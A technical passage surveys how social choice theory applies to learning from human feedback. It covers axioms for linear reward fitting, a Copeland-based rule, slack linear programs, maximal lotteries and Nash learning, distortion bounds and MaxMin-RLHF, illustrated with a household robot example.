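Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each output $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$, a list of $d$ numbers that describe it, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j\,\phi_j(y).$$

The developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights $\theta$. This corresponds to removing the last layer of a trained language model, using the remaining layers to turn each output into numbers, and training a new last layer on people's comparisons. Each annotator also ranks outputs by their own weighted sum of the features.

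The difference in reward between two outputs now depends only on the difference between their feature vectors. This rules out many rankings. If three outputs have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them in only two of the six possible orders, because the output with value 1 can never come first or last.

Ge and colleagues ask whether the fitted ranking meets two conditions:

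- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers one output to another, the first gets the higher reward. This is Arrow's unanimity condition, and it applies to pairs of outputs, whereas earlier sections called a policy Pareto optimal.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and a linear reward can produce it, then the fitted reward produces it.

The second condition requires nothing when majority preferences form a cycle.

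### A fit that overrules all three owners

Suppose Ana and Ben care only about how many jobs the robot finishes each week, and Chloe cares only about how many quiet hours she gets. The robot has four new routines. All three owners prefer L to K, since L has more of both features. On every other pair, Ana and Ben outvote Chloe. The last column gives the rewards from a Bradley–Terry fit to everyone's comparisons, with K's reward set to zero.

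| Routine | Jobs | Quiet hours | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 38 | 0 |
| L | 2 | 40 | −0.012 |
| M | 3 | 8 | 0.44 |
| N | 30 | 6 | 0.87 |

The fit ranks L below K. The explanation starts with a reward that counts jobs and ignores quiet, for which the best weight is about 0.027 per job. With this weight, the model predicts that N, which does at least 27 more jobs than any other routine, wins 67% or 68% of comparisons, close to the actual two-thirds. But M does only two more jobs than K, so the model predicts that M beats K 51% of the time, although two of the three owners prefer M.

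A larger weight on jobs would fix this prediction but make N's lead far too big. A small penalty on quiet hours also raises M's predicted win rate against K, to 61%, because M has 30 fewer quiet hours. The best weights are about +0.015 per job and −0.014 per quiet hour, although nobody in the house dislikes quiet. L gains 0.015 over K for its extra job and loses 0.027 for its two extra quiet hours.

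The unanimous vote for L has little effect on the weights because L and K are similar. Raising the weight on quiet by 0.01 would improve L's position relative to K by only 0.02, but would reduce the leads of M and N over both of them by at least 0.3. The fit also violates majority consistency, because a reward that counts only jobs would produce the majority's ranking of N, M, L, K.

### The unanimity failure theorem

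Ge and colleagues prove that failures like this are possible under a wide range of loss functions. A loss function $\ell$ penalises the model based on the reward of the output an annotator rejected minus the reward of the one they chose. The theorem covers any $\ell$ that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing. The Bradley–Terry, hinge and exponential losses all qualify. For each such loss, there are outputs and annotators for which the best fit violates both conditions. More data wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes the developer has every annotator's complete ranking.

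Their instance has three outputs with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. Two groups of annotators disagree about every pair except one: both prefer the copy of the third output to the original. The disputed comparisons determine the weights almost completely, and the proof places that copy where those weights lower its score. (The published proof gives one group the wrong weights, but a larger weight on the second feature corrects the mistake.)

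*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) reduces the instance to four outputs and compares the weights to a budget. When annotators disagree, large weights increase the loss, because a confident prediction in either direction is badly wrong for some of them. The fit therefore keeps the weights limited and sets them to match comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features.

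A direct limit on the weights can cause the same failure with only one annotator. Suppose the annotator's weights are 0.5 and 1, and three outputs have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The annotator prefers the third output, which scores 0.05, to the second, which scores 0. If the fitted weights must have a total length of 1, the best fit puts nearly all of that length on the first feature, which distinguishes the first output from the other two. The third output then scores below the second.

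### The linear Copeland rule

Ge and colleagues show that fitting the reward only to majority decisions, ignoring how many people are on each side, guarantees majority consistency with almost any non-decreasing loss. But no rule that uses only majority decisions can guarantee Pareto optimality when the reward must be linear. Sometimes no linear reward can match all the majority decisions, so the rule has to violate one of them. Without the vote counts, it can't distinguish a unanimous decision from a 51 to 49 split, so it may violate the unanimous one.

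Their solution adapts Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat in a majority vote. The new rule is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, and it works as follows:

1. List every pair on which the annotators are unanimous, and consider only linear rewards that respect all of them.
2. Among the outputs that such a reward can rank first, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
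3. Keeping that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, then third, and so on.

The rule satisfies both conditions. It also ranks first any output that most annotators rank first, and an output in first place stays there if an annotator moves it up their ranking. It ranks the four routines N, M, L, K. Quiet can still have a positive weight, but an hour of it must count for less than 1/32 of a job, or L would overtake M. Chloe therefore has very little influence on the result, and the rule would also put the original household's P first.

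Checking whether an output can take a given place in the ranking means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. The number of programs grows with the square of the number of outputs, so ranking 2,000 outputs could take about two million of them. Applying the rule also requires knowing which output the majority prefers in every pair and whether anyone disagrees. Annotators usually judge only a few pairs each, so Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this information from samples, or fitting weights to each annotator's comparisons and inferring a complete ranking. Unanimity is hard to estimate from a sample because the sample may miss a single dissenter.

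Like Copeland's original rule, the new rule lacks separability, the property that if two groups of annotators would each produce the same ranking, the combined group produces it too. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that disagrees with annotators on the fewest pairs, keeps separability in the linear setting but loses Pareto optimality, and forcing it to respect unanimous pairs makes it lose separability.

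### More flexible rewards and more even data

Developers are unlikely to replace their training method with a sequence of linear programs, so Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether fitting with a loss function can work if the reward model or the data changes.

A more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee Pareto optimality. They prove that polynomial rewards of any fixed degree can violate both conditions, even with two features and three annotators. For degree $k$, their example has $k(k+1)+2$ outputs, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic one and 14 for a cubic one. The November 2026 version of the paper adds a similar result for small neural networks. With one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, the best fit can still reverse a unanimous preference under some limit on the size of the parameters. They conjecture that this also holds for deeper networks and for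 transformers, the type of network used in language models.

Each instance is built to make a particular class of rewards fail. A polynomial of high enough degree could give the 14 outputs any scores, and the Borda theorem would then guarantee Pareto optimality. A developer with a fixed dataset can therefore avoid the problem by using a large enough model, but no fixed model avoids it for every dataset.

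Changing the data is more promising. The difference between the two outputs' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward fitted with a standard loss satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal lengths, and if at least two annotators have different directions. The guarantee extends to outputs that nobody has compared.

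The proof relies on symmetry. With such even data, turning the fitted weights towards an annotator's own weights, without changing their length, always reduces that annotator's share of the loss. If the fitted weights reversed a unanimous preference, turning them towards that preference would bring them closer to every annotator's weights and reduce the total loss, so they could not have been the best fit.

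Covering the directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths vary. The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. In the example with K and L, rescaling alone puts L back above K. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones.

Majority consistency can fail even with uniform data. The earlier conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* said that uniform data recovers "the axiomatic guarantees", while the November version claims this only for Pareto optimality. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable here. If annotators fall into two camps, it requires the reward to follow the first camp completely when that camp has 51% of the annotators, and the second completely when the first has 49%, though a compromise might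 be better in both cases.

### What it costs to impose both conditions

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, take the features and comparisons as given and impose the conditions directly. They add an adjustment $\varepsilon_y$, called slack, to each output's linear reward:

$$r(y) = \sum_j \theta_j\,\phi_j(y) + \varepsilon_y.$$

A linear program then finds the smallest total slack for which the reward respects every unanimous pair and every majority decision by at least a chosen margin $\eta$. If the majority decisions contain cycles, the method first drops enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. A solution always exists, even when annotators' own rankings don't fit the linear model. Finding it takes one linear program instead of the many that the Copeland-based rule needs.

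For $m$ outputs, the total slack is at most about $\eta m^2/4$, and some cases require at least half that much. The slack depends on the margin, so it isn't an absolute measure of how hard the constraints are to satisfy. If a linear reward can satisfy all the constraints, no slack is needed when the margin is small enough, but a large enough margin requires some.

The slack exists only for outputs in the dataset, so a reward model can score new outputs only with the linear part, which may violate constraints that the slack helped satisfy. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second linear program that also penalises the linear part whenever it falls short of the margin.

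They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups find common ground. In each group, five people ranked four AI-written statements about a question. The test used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features from a fixed language model. The table shows how many preferences the linear part of each reward reversed.

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All pairs | Time |
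|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 50 minutes |
| Least slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 5 minutes |
| Least slack, with penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 12 minutes |

The total slack was about 0.002 for the first program, although the bound would have allowed 10.

The programs' advantage on unanimous pairs largely disappears with fewer features. Nasipuri and colleagues ran eight more tests with between 25 and 500 features, and in five of them Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous pairs than either program. With 500 features, it reversed 3.3%, compared with 5.1% for the program with the penalty. This is probably because the programs treat every constraint alike, whereas a 5–0 vote affects a Bradley–Terry fit much more than a 3–2 vote. The programs still reversed fewer of the other majority pairs than Bradley–Terry did in all eight tests.

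These figures count errors on the same pairs that the methods were fitted to, so they don't show how well any of the rewards would rank new statements. The researchers also limited the Bradley–Terry fit to 100 iterations, and a longer run might have done better.

### Whether these failures matter when the features are trained too

Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the linear model is a convenient special case, because developers often train the features along with the final weights. Training the features lets a reward model separate outputs that fixed features would force together, and brings it closer to the independent scores that the Borda theorem assumes. None of these papers measures how often a fully trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

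*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* lets the features vary and splits the reward model's excess loss into two parts. The first comes from features that fail to distinguish outputs about which people have different preferences. The second comes from preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as cycles. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they reveal more cycles.

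In the choice between kitchen, garden and laundry, for example, if the features distinguish all three jobs, the best reward gives them equal scores. It therefore predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although the true figure is two-thirds, and all the excess loss comes from the cycle. If the features can't distinguish the kitchen from the laundry, the predictions and the total loss are the same, but all of the loss is now attributed to missing information.

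In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations, the first part of the loss fell and the second rose as the number of features grew, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. A perfect fit could always ignore extra features, so the later rise in the total probably reflects how the researchers fitted or constrained the reward. The paper also models repeated rounds in which the features and reward are refitted and the system's outputs shift towards those with higher rewards. Neither part of the loss is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next, and the process settles only when every output the system still produces has the same reward.

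Complete agreement is also rare in a large group of annotators. Halpern and colleagues reply that a method that ignores unanimous agreement, the strongest possible consensus, violates a condition that every standard voting rule meets. Agreement is common in small groups, and the percentages in the table imply that the five people agreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters most when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that guide an AI's judgements of outputs. A violation would then mean preferring an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

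The two outputs in each reversed pair in these proofs are nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. But the weights that cause the reversal can do more harm when used to score new outputs. Suppose the robot learns a routine that finishes 31 jobs and leaves 41 quiet hours, which all three owners would prefer to K, L, M and N. The fitted weights give this routine a reward of 0.41, lower than the rewards for M and N, because they penalize quiet hours.

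## Choosing a policy that no other policy beats in a vote

A reward model ranks the options by score, even when majority preferences form a cycle. Another approach is to use the results of pairwise votes instead of scores, and look for a policy that would not lose a vote against any other policy. At least one such policy always exists if policies can choose at random.

For two options $y$ and $z$, the majority margin is the share of people who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $z$:

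$$M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y).$$

To compare two lotteries, draw one option from each and average the margin over the possible draws. A lottery $p$ is maximal if this average is never negative, whatever the other lottery $q$ is:

$$\sum_{y,z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \ge 0.$$

The definition describes a game in which two players each pick an option, and the second pays the first the margin between their picks. The game is symmetric, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees each player a random strategy that never loses on average. Those strategies are the maximal lotteries, and a linear program can find one. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984, and notes that almost every combination of preferences has only one maximal lottery.

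Suppose 25% of people rank three options in the order x, y, z, 40% rank them y, z, x, and 35% rank them z, x, y. Then 60% prefer x to y, 65% prefer y to z, and 75% prefer z to x, so the margins are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The maximal lottery therefore picks x with probability 0.3, y with 0.5 and z with 0.2. Against x, the lottery loses by 0.2 when it draws y, which is half the time, and wins by 0.5 when it draws z, which is a fifth of the time, so its average margin is zero. It also breaks even against y and z. A reward model fitted to the same votes would score z highest, since z has the highest average win rate, even though the lottery picks z least often.

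Maximal lotteries have several properties that other voting rules lack. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) lists four kinds of consistency. Maximal lotteries choose a Condorcet winner with certainty when one exists, and exact copies of an option make no difference. They also satisfy a form of separability, which the Copeland-based rule of Ge and colleagues lacks, and a similar condition for combining two sets of options.

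The rule isn't strategyproof. When the three owners disagree in a circle about whether to start with the kitchen, the garden or the laundry, the lottery gives each job a probability of one-third. If Ana falsely ranks the garden above the kitchen, the garden beats both other jobs and wins with certainty. If she values the kitchen at 10, the garden at 8 and the laundry at 0, this raises her expected value from 6 to 8.

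### Training a model against itself

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same idea to language models. They first train a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and predicts the share of people who would prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle, and the correct prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other answers people compared.

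The aim is then to find the policy with the best result against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. When both players use $\pi^*$, neither can do better by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. (This is a different idea from Nash's bargaining solution.) For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, $\pi^*$ is a maximal lottery. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* simulated the earlier example in which three of five people like blue best. RLHF chose red almost every time, and a method based on maximal lotteries chose blue almost every time.

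Nobody can list every possible answer, so developers approximate the equilibrium by self-play. The model writes two answers, the preference model compares them, and training makes the preferred one more likely. If the preferences are cyclic, a model that usually answers x can learn to answer z, then y, then x again. The average of all its past versions can still approach the equilibrium, but keeping many versions of a large model takes a lot of storage.

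Munos and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm called Nash-MD, in which the model plays against a blend of itself and the starting model. If $\pi_t$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ the starting one, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\tau$ the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, the opponent and the update are

$$\tilde\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_0(y)^{\eta\tau}, \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \tilde\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \tilde\pi_t)}.$$

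With a suitably decreasing learning rate, the latest version itself converges to the equilibrium of the game with the penalty. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from the equilibrium, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. If $\tau$ is 0.1, this bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 steps. The proof assumes that training can set each answer's probability separately, which isn't true of a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses models with shared parameters, finds that plain self-play may be unstable, and proposes a more stable version.

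### What the penalty changes

In the game with the penalty, each player loses $\tau$ times the KL divergence of its policy from the starting model. This keeps the policy close to answers that the preference model can judge accurately, and it guarantees that there is exactly one equilibrium. At that equilibrium,

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

This is the RLHF formula with a different reward, namely an answer's chance of beating the policy's own answers.

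In the household, P is the Condorcet winner, so without a penalty the maximal lottery always picks P and gives Chloe a utility of 0. If the starting policy chooses each routine equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1, the equilibrium chooses P about 65% of the time, R 17%, S 11% and Q 8%, and Chloe's expected utility rises to about 2.3. If $\tau$ is 0.01, the robot almost always chooses P. The penalty helps Chloe only because the starting policy happened to include quiet routines, and it would help her just as much if she barely minded the noise.

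Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents diverse preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, one group prefers B to A, a second prefers A to C, and a third prefers C to B. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, RLHF always chooses A. If the first group grows to 40% and the others shrink to 30% each, RLHF always chooses B. The maximal lottery changes less, from probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30% for A, B and C to 30%, 30% and 40%.

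The lottery is less abrupt, but its probabilities don't measure support. In this example, each option's probability equals the size of the one group that has no view about it, so B becomes less likely as the group that prefers it grows.

### Why votes do not reveal total utility

As an earlier example showed, evenly split votes can hide which answer has the higher average utility. If one person answered the same question many times, inconsistencies in their choices could reveal how much they care, but this doesn't work when developers pool answers from many people.

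Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99% of the time. In one population, about 19% of people value answer A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 81% value B at 0.1 and A at 0. The minority choose A 99% of the time, and the majority choose B about 61% of the time. Overall, A and B each win half the votes, although A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.08. In a second population, the roles of A and B are reversed, so the votes are still split evenly but B has the higher average utility. No amount of voting data can distinguish the two populations if each person votes only once.

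The minority care ten times as much as the majority, but their choices are only about four times as far from an even split (49 percentage points instead of 11). Halpern and colleagues explain that the same problem arises whenever the chance of choosing an answer isn't linear in the difference in utility.

### How much utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss by distortion. Here, a training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, over all populations, of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves with unlimited data. The paper assumes that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model in which a choice-precision parameter, $\beta$, multiplies the differences in utility. People choose at random if $\beta$ is 0, and almost always choose what they like more if $\beta$ is large.

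If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

which is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. For people who choose the worst answer over the best 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. The proof uses populations like the one above, with one answer that a minority loves hidden among many others. Every vote is a tie, so a method can only guess which answer it is.

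Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. The table shows how its distortion compares with RLHF's as $\beta$ grows.

| Setting | RLHF | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on leaving the starting model | At least about $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | About $\beta/2$ |
| KL limit | At least exponential in $\beta$ in the worst case | About $\beta/2$ |
| KL limit, and the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently | No bound | About $\beta/2$ |

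The proof for Nash learning is short. Let $c = (1-e^{-\beta})/(1+e^{-\beta})$, which is the margin by which a person favours an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. For any two answers, worth $u$ and $v$ to someone, that person's margin for the first is at most $\frac{\beta}{2}u - cv$, because the logistic curve is steepest at zero and flattens as the difference grows. Now compare the Nash policy with the policy that has the highest average utility, writing $W$ for average utility. The Nash policy doesn't lose to any policy on average, so

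$$0 \le \tfrac{\beta}{2}\,W(\text{Nash}) - c\,W(\text{best}).$$

Rearranging gives a ratio of at most $\beta/(2c)$, the same as the lower limit.

The argument still holds when both policies must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the starting model. With a penalty instead of a fixed limit, the guarantee covers only policies that are no further from the starting model than the Nash policy is. The Nash policy can therefore still lose to a policy that favors an excellent answer the starting model almost never gives.

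RLHF does worse under such a limit because its rewards may be accurate only for answers the trained model can't give. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that the starting model almost never gives, so the trained model must choose between A and B. Let $\beta$ be 4.6, and let 4% of people value B at 1 and the other two answers at 0, while 96% value C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets a higher reward than A. RLHF then chooses B, although 70% of people would choose A over B and A's average utility is five times as high. Nash learning compares A with B directly and chooses A.

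This example works only if the answers compared in training differ sharply from the answers the model itself gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how RLHF performs when the two match. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* reports more reassuring results for that case.

### A good average can hide a bad result for some people

P gives the household a total utility of 14, while the best routine gives 17, a ratio of only 1.21. The robot does well by this measure, although Chloe gets nothing. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient when people differ.

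The guarantee also gets weaker as people choose more consistently. If they always choose what they prefer, there is no bound. For instance, if 51% of people prefer one answer by 0.01 units of utility and 49% prefer the other by 1, the maximal lottery always picks the first. Total utility is about 1/96 of what it could be.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested how Nash learning affects subgroups. They used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and calculated distortion for six overlapping groups, including groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. Compared with choosing a coffee uniformly at random, Nash learning raised average welfare for the whole population but lowered it for several subgroups. Its distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 for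 the random choice.

Their own method learns a policy that can give different lotteries to members of different groups, and its figure was 1.08. In theory, it offers every group the same guarantee that Nash learning offers the whole population, and a better one to groups whose members agree. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by judgement after some exposure to the data, so the improvement may be a different size for other groups. The method can't help when everyone has to live with the same outcome, as the household does.

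Random choice isn't a safe alternative in general. A second test used AI-generated ratings of six answers to a science question, including two that were factually wrong. Random choice had a worst-group distortion of 1.74, compared with 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.07 for the group-based method.

### Experiments with language models

In Munos and colleagues' first experiments, on summarising text, another language model, PaLM 2, preferred their best Nash-MD model's summaries to those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Results depended heavily on the opponent used in training. A model trained only against the starting model won 14.8% of comparisons with the RLHF model, and one trained only against itself won 48.9%. The researchers say that the experiment does not show Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference.

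*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) independently reimplemented a successor called Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o rates them alongside an answer of its own. The model then trains on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, and Mistral 7B's rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

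GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and the opponent, and the team trained each configuration only once, in 2024. Mistral's answers also became more than five times as long. The more important limitation for groups of people is that GPT-4o scored each answer, and preferences based on scores can't form a cycle. The results therefore show that the training procedure can improve a model, but not that it handles conflicting preferences well. Tsai and colleagues note that the theory's guarantees don't apply to the practical procedure.

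*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) stays closer to the definition and doesn't retrain the model. For each prompt, the method samples 64 answers, compares all 2,016 pairs using a preference model, and finds the maximal lottery with a linear program. With another AI model as judge, the win rate against reference answers rose from 62.9% to 73.5% for summaries. On two sets of general instructions, it rose from 44.1% to 68.8% and from 23.9% to 48.8%.

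They also prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can be from unbeatable. The bound is proportional to the preference model's typical error divided by the starting model's probability of giving its rarest answer. With 100 equally likely answers, an error of one percentage point makes the bound useless, and no method of this kind can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Other researchers have extended Nash learning to games with more than two players, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends it to models that generate images. The language-model experiments described here all used AI judges, so they don't show whether people who disagree would find the results fairer.

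### Random answers and small majorities

A system that follows a maximal lottery may give two people different answers to the same moral question. That is hard to defend if one answer is right, or if people expect similar cases to be treated alike. A majority may also still prefer another option to the one the lottery draws. If it draws x in the example with 25%, 40% and 35%, three-quarters of people would rather have z.

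*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* quotes an earlier argument that nothing could be fairer than such a lottery, but that the public must be consulted, and perhaps educated, before anyone uses it. The definition doesn't specify how often to draw, so a developer could also draw once and give everyone the same answer. This would make the system consistent, but a single draw would settle the question for everybody.

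In practice, too little randomness may be the more common problem. The lottery randomises between two answers only when they are exactly tied, so 50.5% of people can decide a moral question for everyone. A random dictatorship would at least give the other side its preferred answer almost half the time.

Small majorities also make the rule sensitive to near-duplicates. Adding the second laundry option, which changed the result under Copeland's rule, doesn't affect the lottery over the household's three jobs. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a near-copy can change a maximal lottery however similar it is to the original. Suppose 50.5% of people prefer x to y, so the lottery always picks x. Now add x′, which is almost identical to x. If 50.5% prefer x′ to x and 50.5% prefer y to x′, the three options form a cycle with equal margins, and the lottery picks each with probability one-third.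 Adding x′ therefore raises y's probability from zero to one-third, and the same would happen with majorities of 50.001%.

A penalty reduces this sensitivity. With $\tau$ at 0.1, majorities of 50.5% barely move the policy away from the starting model, whether or not x′ is available. The starting model therefore almost entirely determines how often the system gives an answer that most people oppose.

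## Estimating each person's utility and setting limits on harm

Pooled votes show how many people prefer an answer, but not how well it serves each person. A developer who estimates each person's utility separately can choose a welfare function openly and limit how bad the outcome can be for anyone. This requires more information about each person than a single vote provides.

### What to ask each person

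Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities, or maximises the smallest one, selects the first answer. To apply such a rule, a developer has to know how widely people's utilities vary.

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that one comparison per person can't show how people's preferences differ, however many people take part. Suppose half the annotators like formal answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly. In the Bradley–Terry model, if the first group chooses the more formal answer 80% of the time, the second chooses it 20% of the time, so the votes split evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about formality. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies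 a related ambiguity. Disagreement in pairwise data may come from lasting differences between people, or from people who have no preference but must choose because the format requires it.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) examines how many comparisons a developer needs from each person. Utilities are again weighted sums of an answer's features, and each person's vector of weights has length one. With enough people, one comparison each reveals the population's average weights, which is enough to find the answer with the highest total utility, but it doesn't reveal how much the weights vary between people. Two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of weights, and so does a single comparison that people answer only if their preference is strong.

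For example, one population might be evenly divided over formality and indifferent to humour, while another is evenly divided over humour and indifferent to formality. Any single question splits both populations evenly. But suppose each person chooses between a formal and an informal answer twice, once when the formal answer is slightly funnier and once when it is slightly less funny. People who care about formality will choose the formal answer both times or neither time, while people who care about humour will choose it exactly once.

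Chidambaram and colleagues instead recommend letting each person choose among three answers rather than two. Suppose the answers are informal, neutral and formal. If nobody cares about formality, a third of people choose the neutral answer. If half the people like formality and half dislike it, and each step in formality changes a person's reward by 3 points, fewer than 5% choose the neutral answer. Halpern and colleagues also report that the time people take to respond can indicate how strong their preferences are.

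The previous section showed that votes can hide which answer has the highest total utility. Ge and colleagues can identify that answer from one comparison per person because they assume that the developer can find a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features, and that everyone's weights have the same length. Under the second assumption, as with the normalisation methods for weighted sums, a person who hardly minds what a chatbot does counts as caring just as much overall as a person who minds a great deal. The method is also hard to use in practice because many datasets don't record which comparisons came from the same person.

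A developer that knows how utilities vary can penalise inequality. Ge and colleagues consider an objective equal to average utility minus $\alpha$ times the standard deviation of people's utilities. Applied to the household's four routines, this selects Q if $\alpha$ is below about 0.16, R if it is between 0.16 and 0.35, and S if it is higher. But the standard deviation also rises when somebody does unusually well. With $\alpha$ at 1, the formula ranks utilities of 5, 5 and 5 above 5, 5 and 8, although raising the third person's utility from 5 to 8 would harm nobody.

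### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, made an early attempt to protect minorities when training a language model. Their method assumes that annotators belong to a few groups with different reward functions, and that the dataset records who made each comparison. It starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own annotators' data, and repeats. If $r_u$ is the reward function of group $u$, the method then looks for the policy that achieves

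$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the last term is the usual penalty for leaving the starting model $\pi_0$. In practice, training repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model in that group's favour.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate the method with what they call an impossibility result. They prove that, for each group, the policy ordinary RLHF produces falls short of the policy that would be best for that group alone by at least an amount proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the group's share of the population and $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are. This minimum shortfall is therefore 1.8 times as high for a group with a 10% share as for an equally distinctive group with a 50% share. When two groups have different ideal policies, however, any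 single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, must fall short for at least one of them.

In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because neither group objected to what the other wanted.

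A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from two groups with different preferences. The table shows how accurately a single reward model predicted each group's choices as the minority group shrank. It also shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answers over the original Tulu2-7B's.

| Training data or method | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
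|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | | | 57.5% | 60.0% |

A two-to-one majority was enough to make the single reward model worse than guessing for the minority. The comparison of win rates is less convincing. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have had equal numbers of annotators from both groups, so it should be compared with the 1:1 row. Compared with that row, it gained 8 points for the second group, but in two similar experiments it gained only 2 and 3. The test used 50 instructions, too few to measure such small differences reliably.

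### From the worst-off group to other objectives

Later methods still estimated separate preferences but changed the objective. One reason to change it is that comparisons don't show which group is worst off. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to all of Ana's utilities wouldn't change any of her choices. Routine S has the highest minimum utility with the household's original numbers, but R does once 5 is added to Ana's, because she is then no longer the worst off under any routine.

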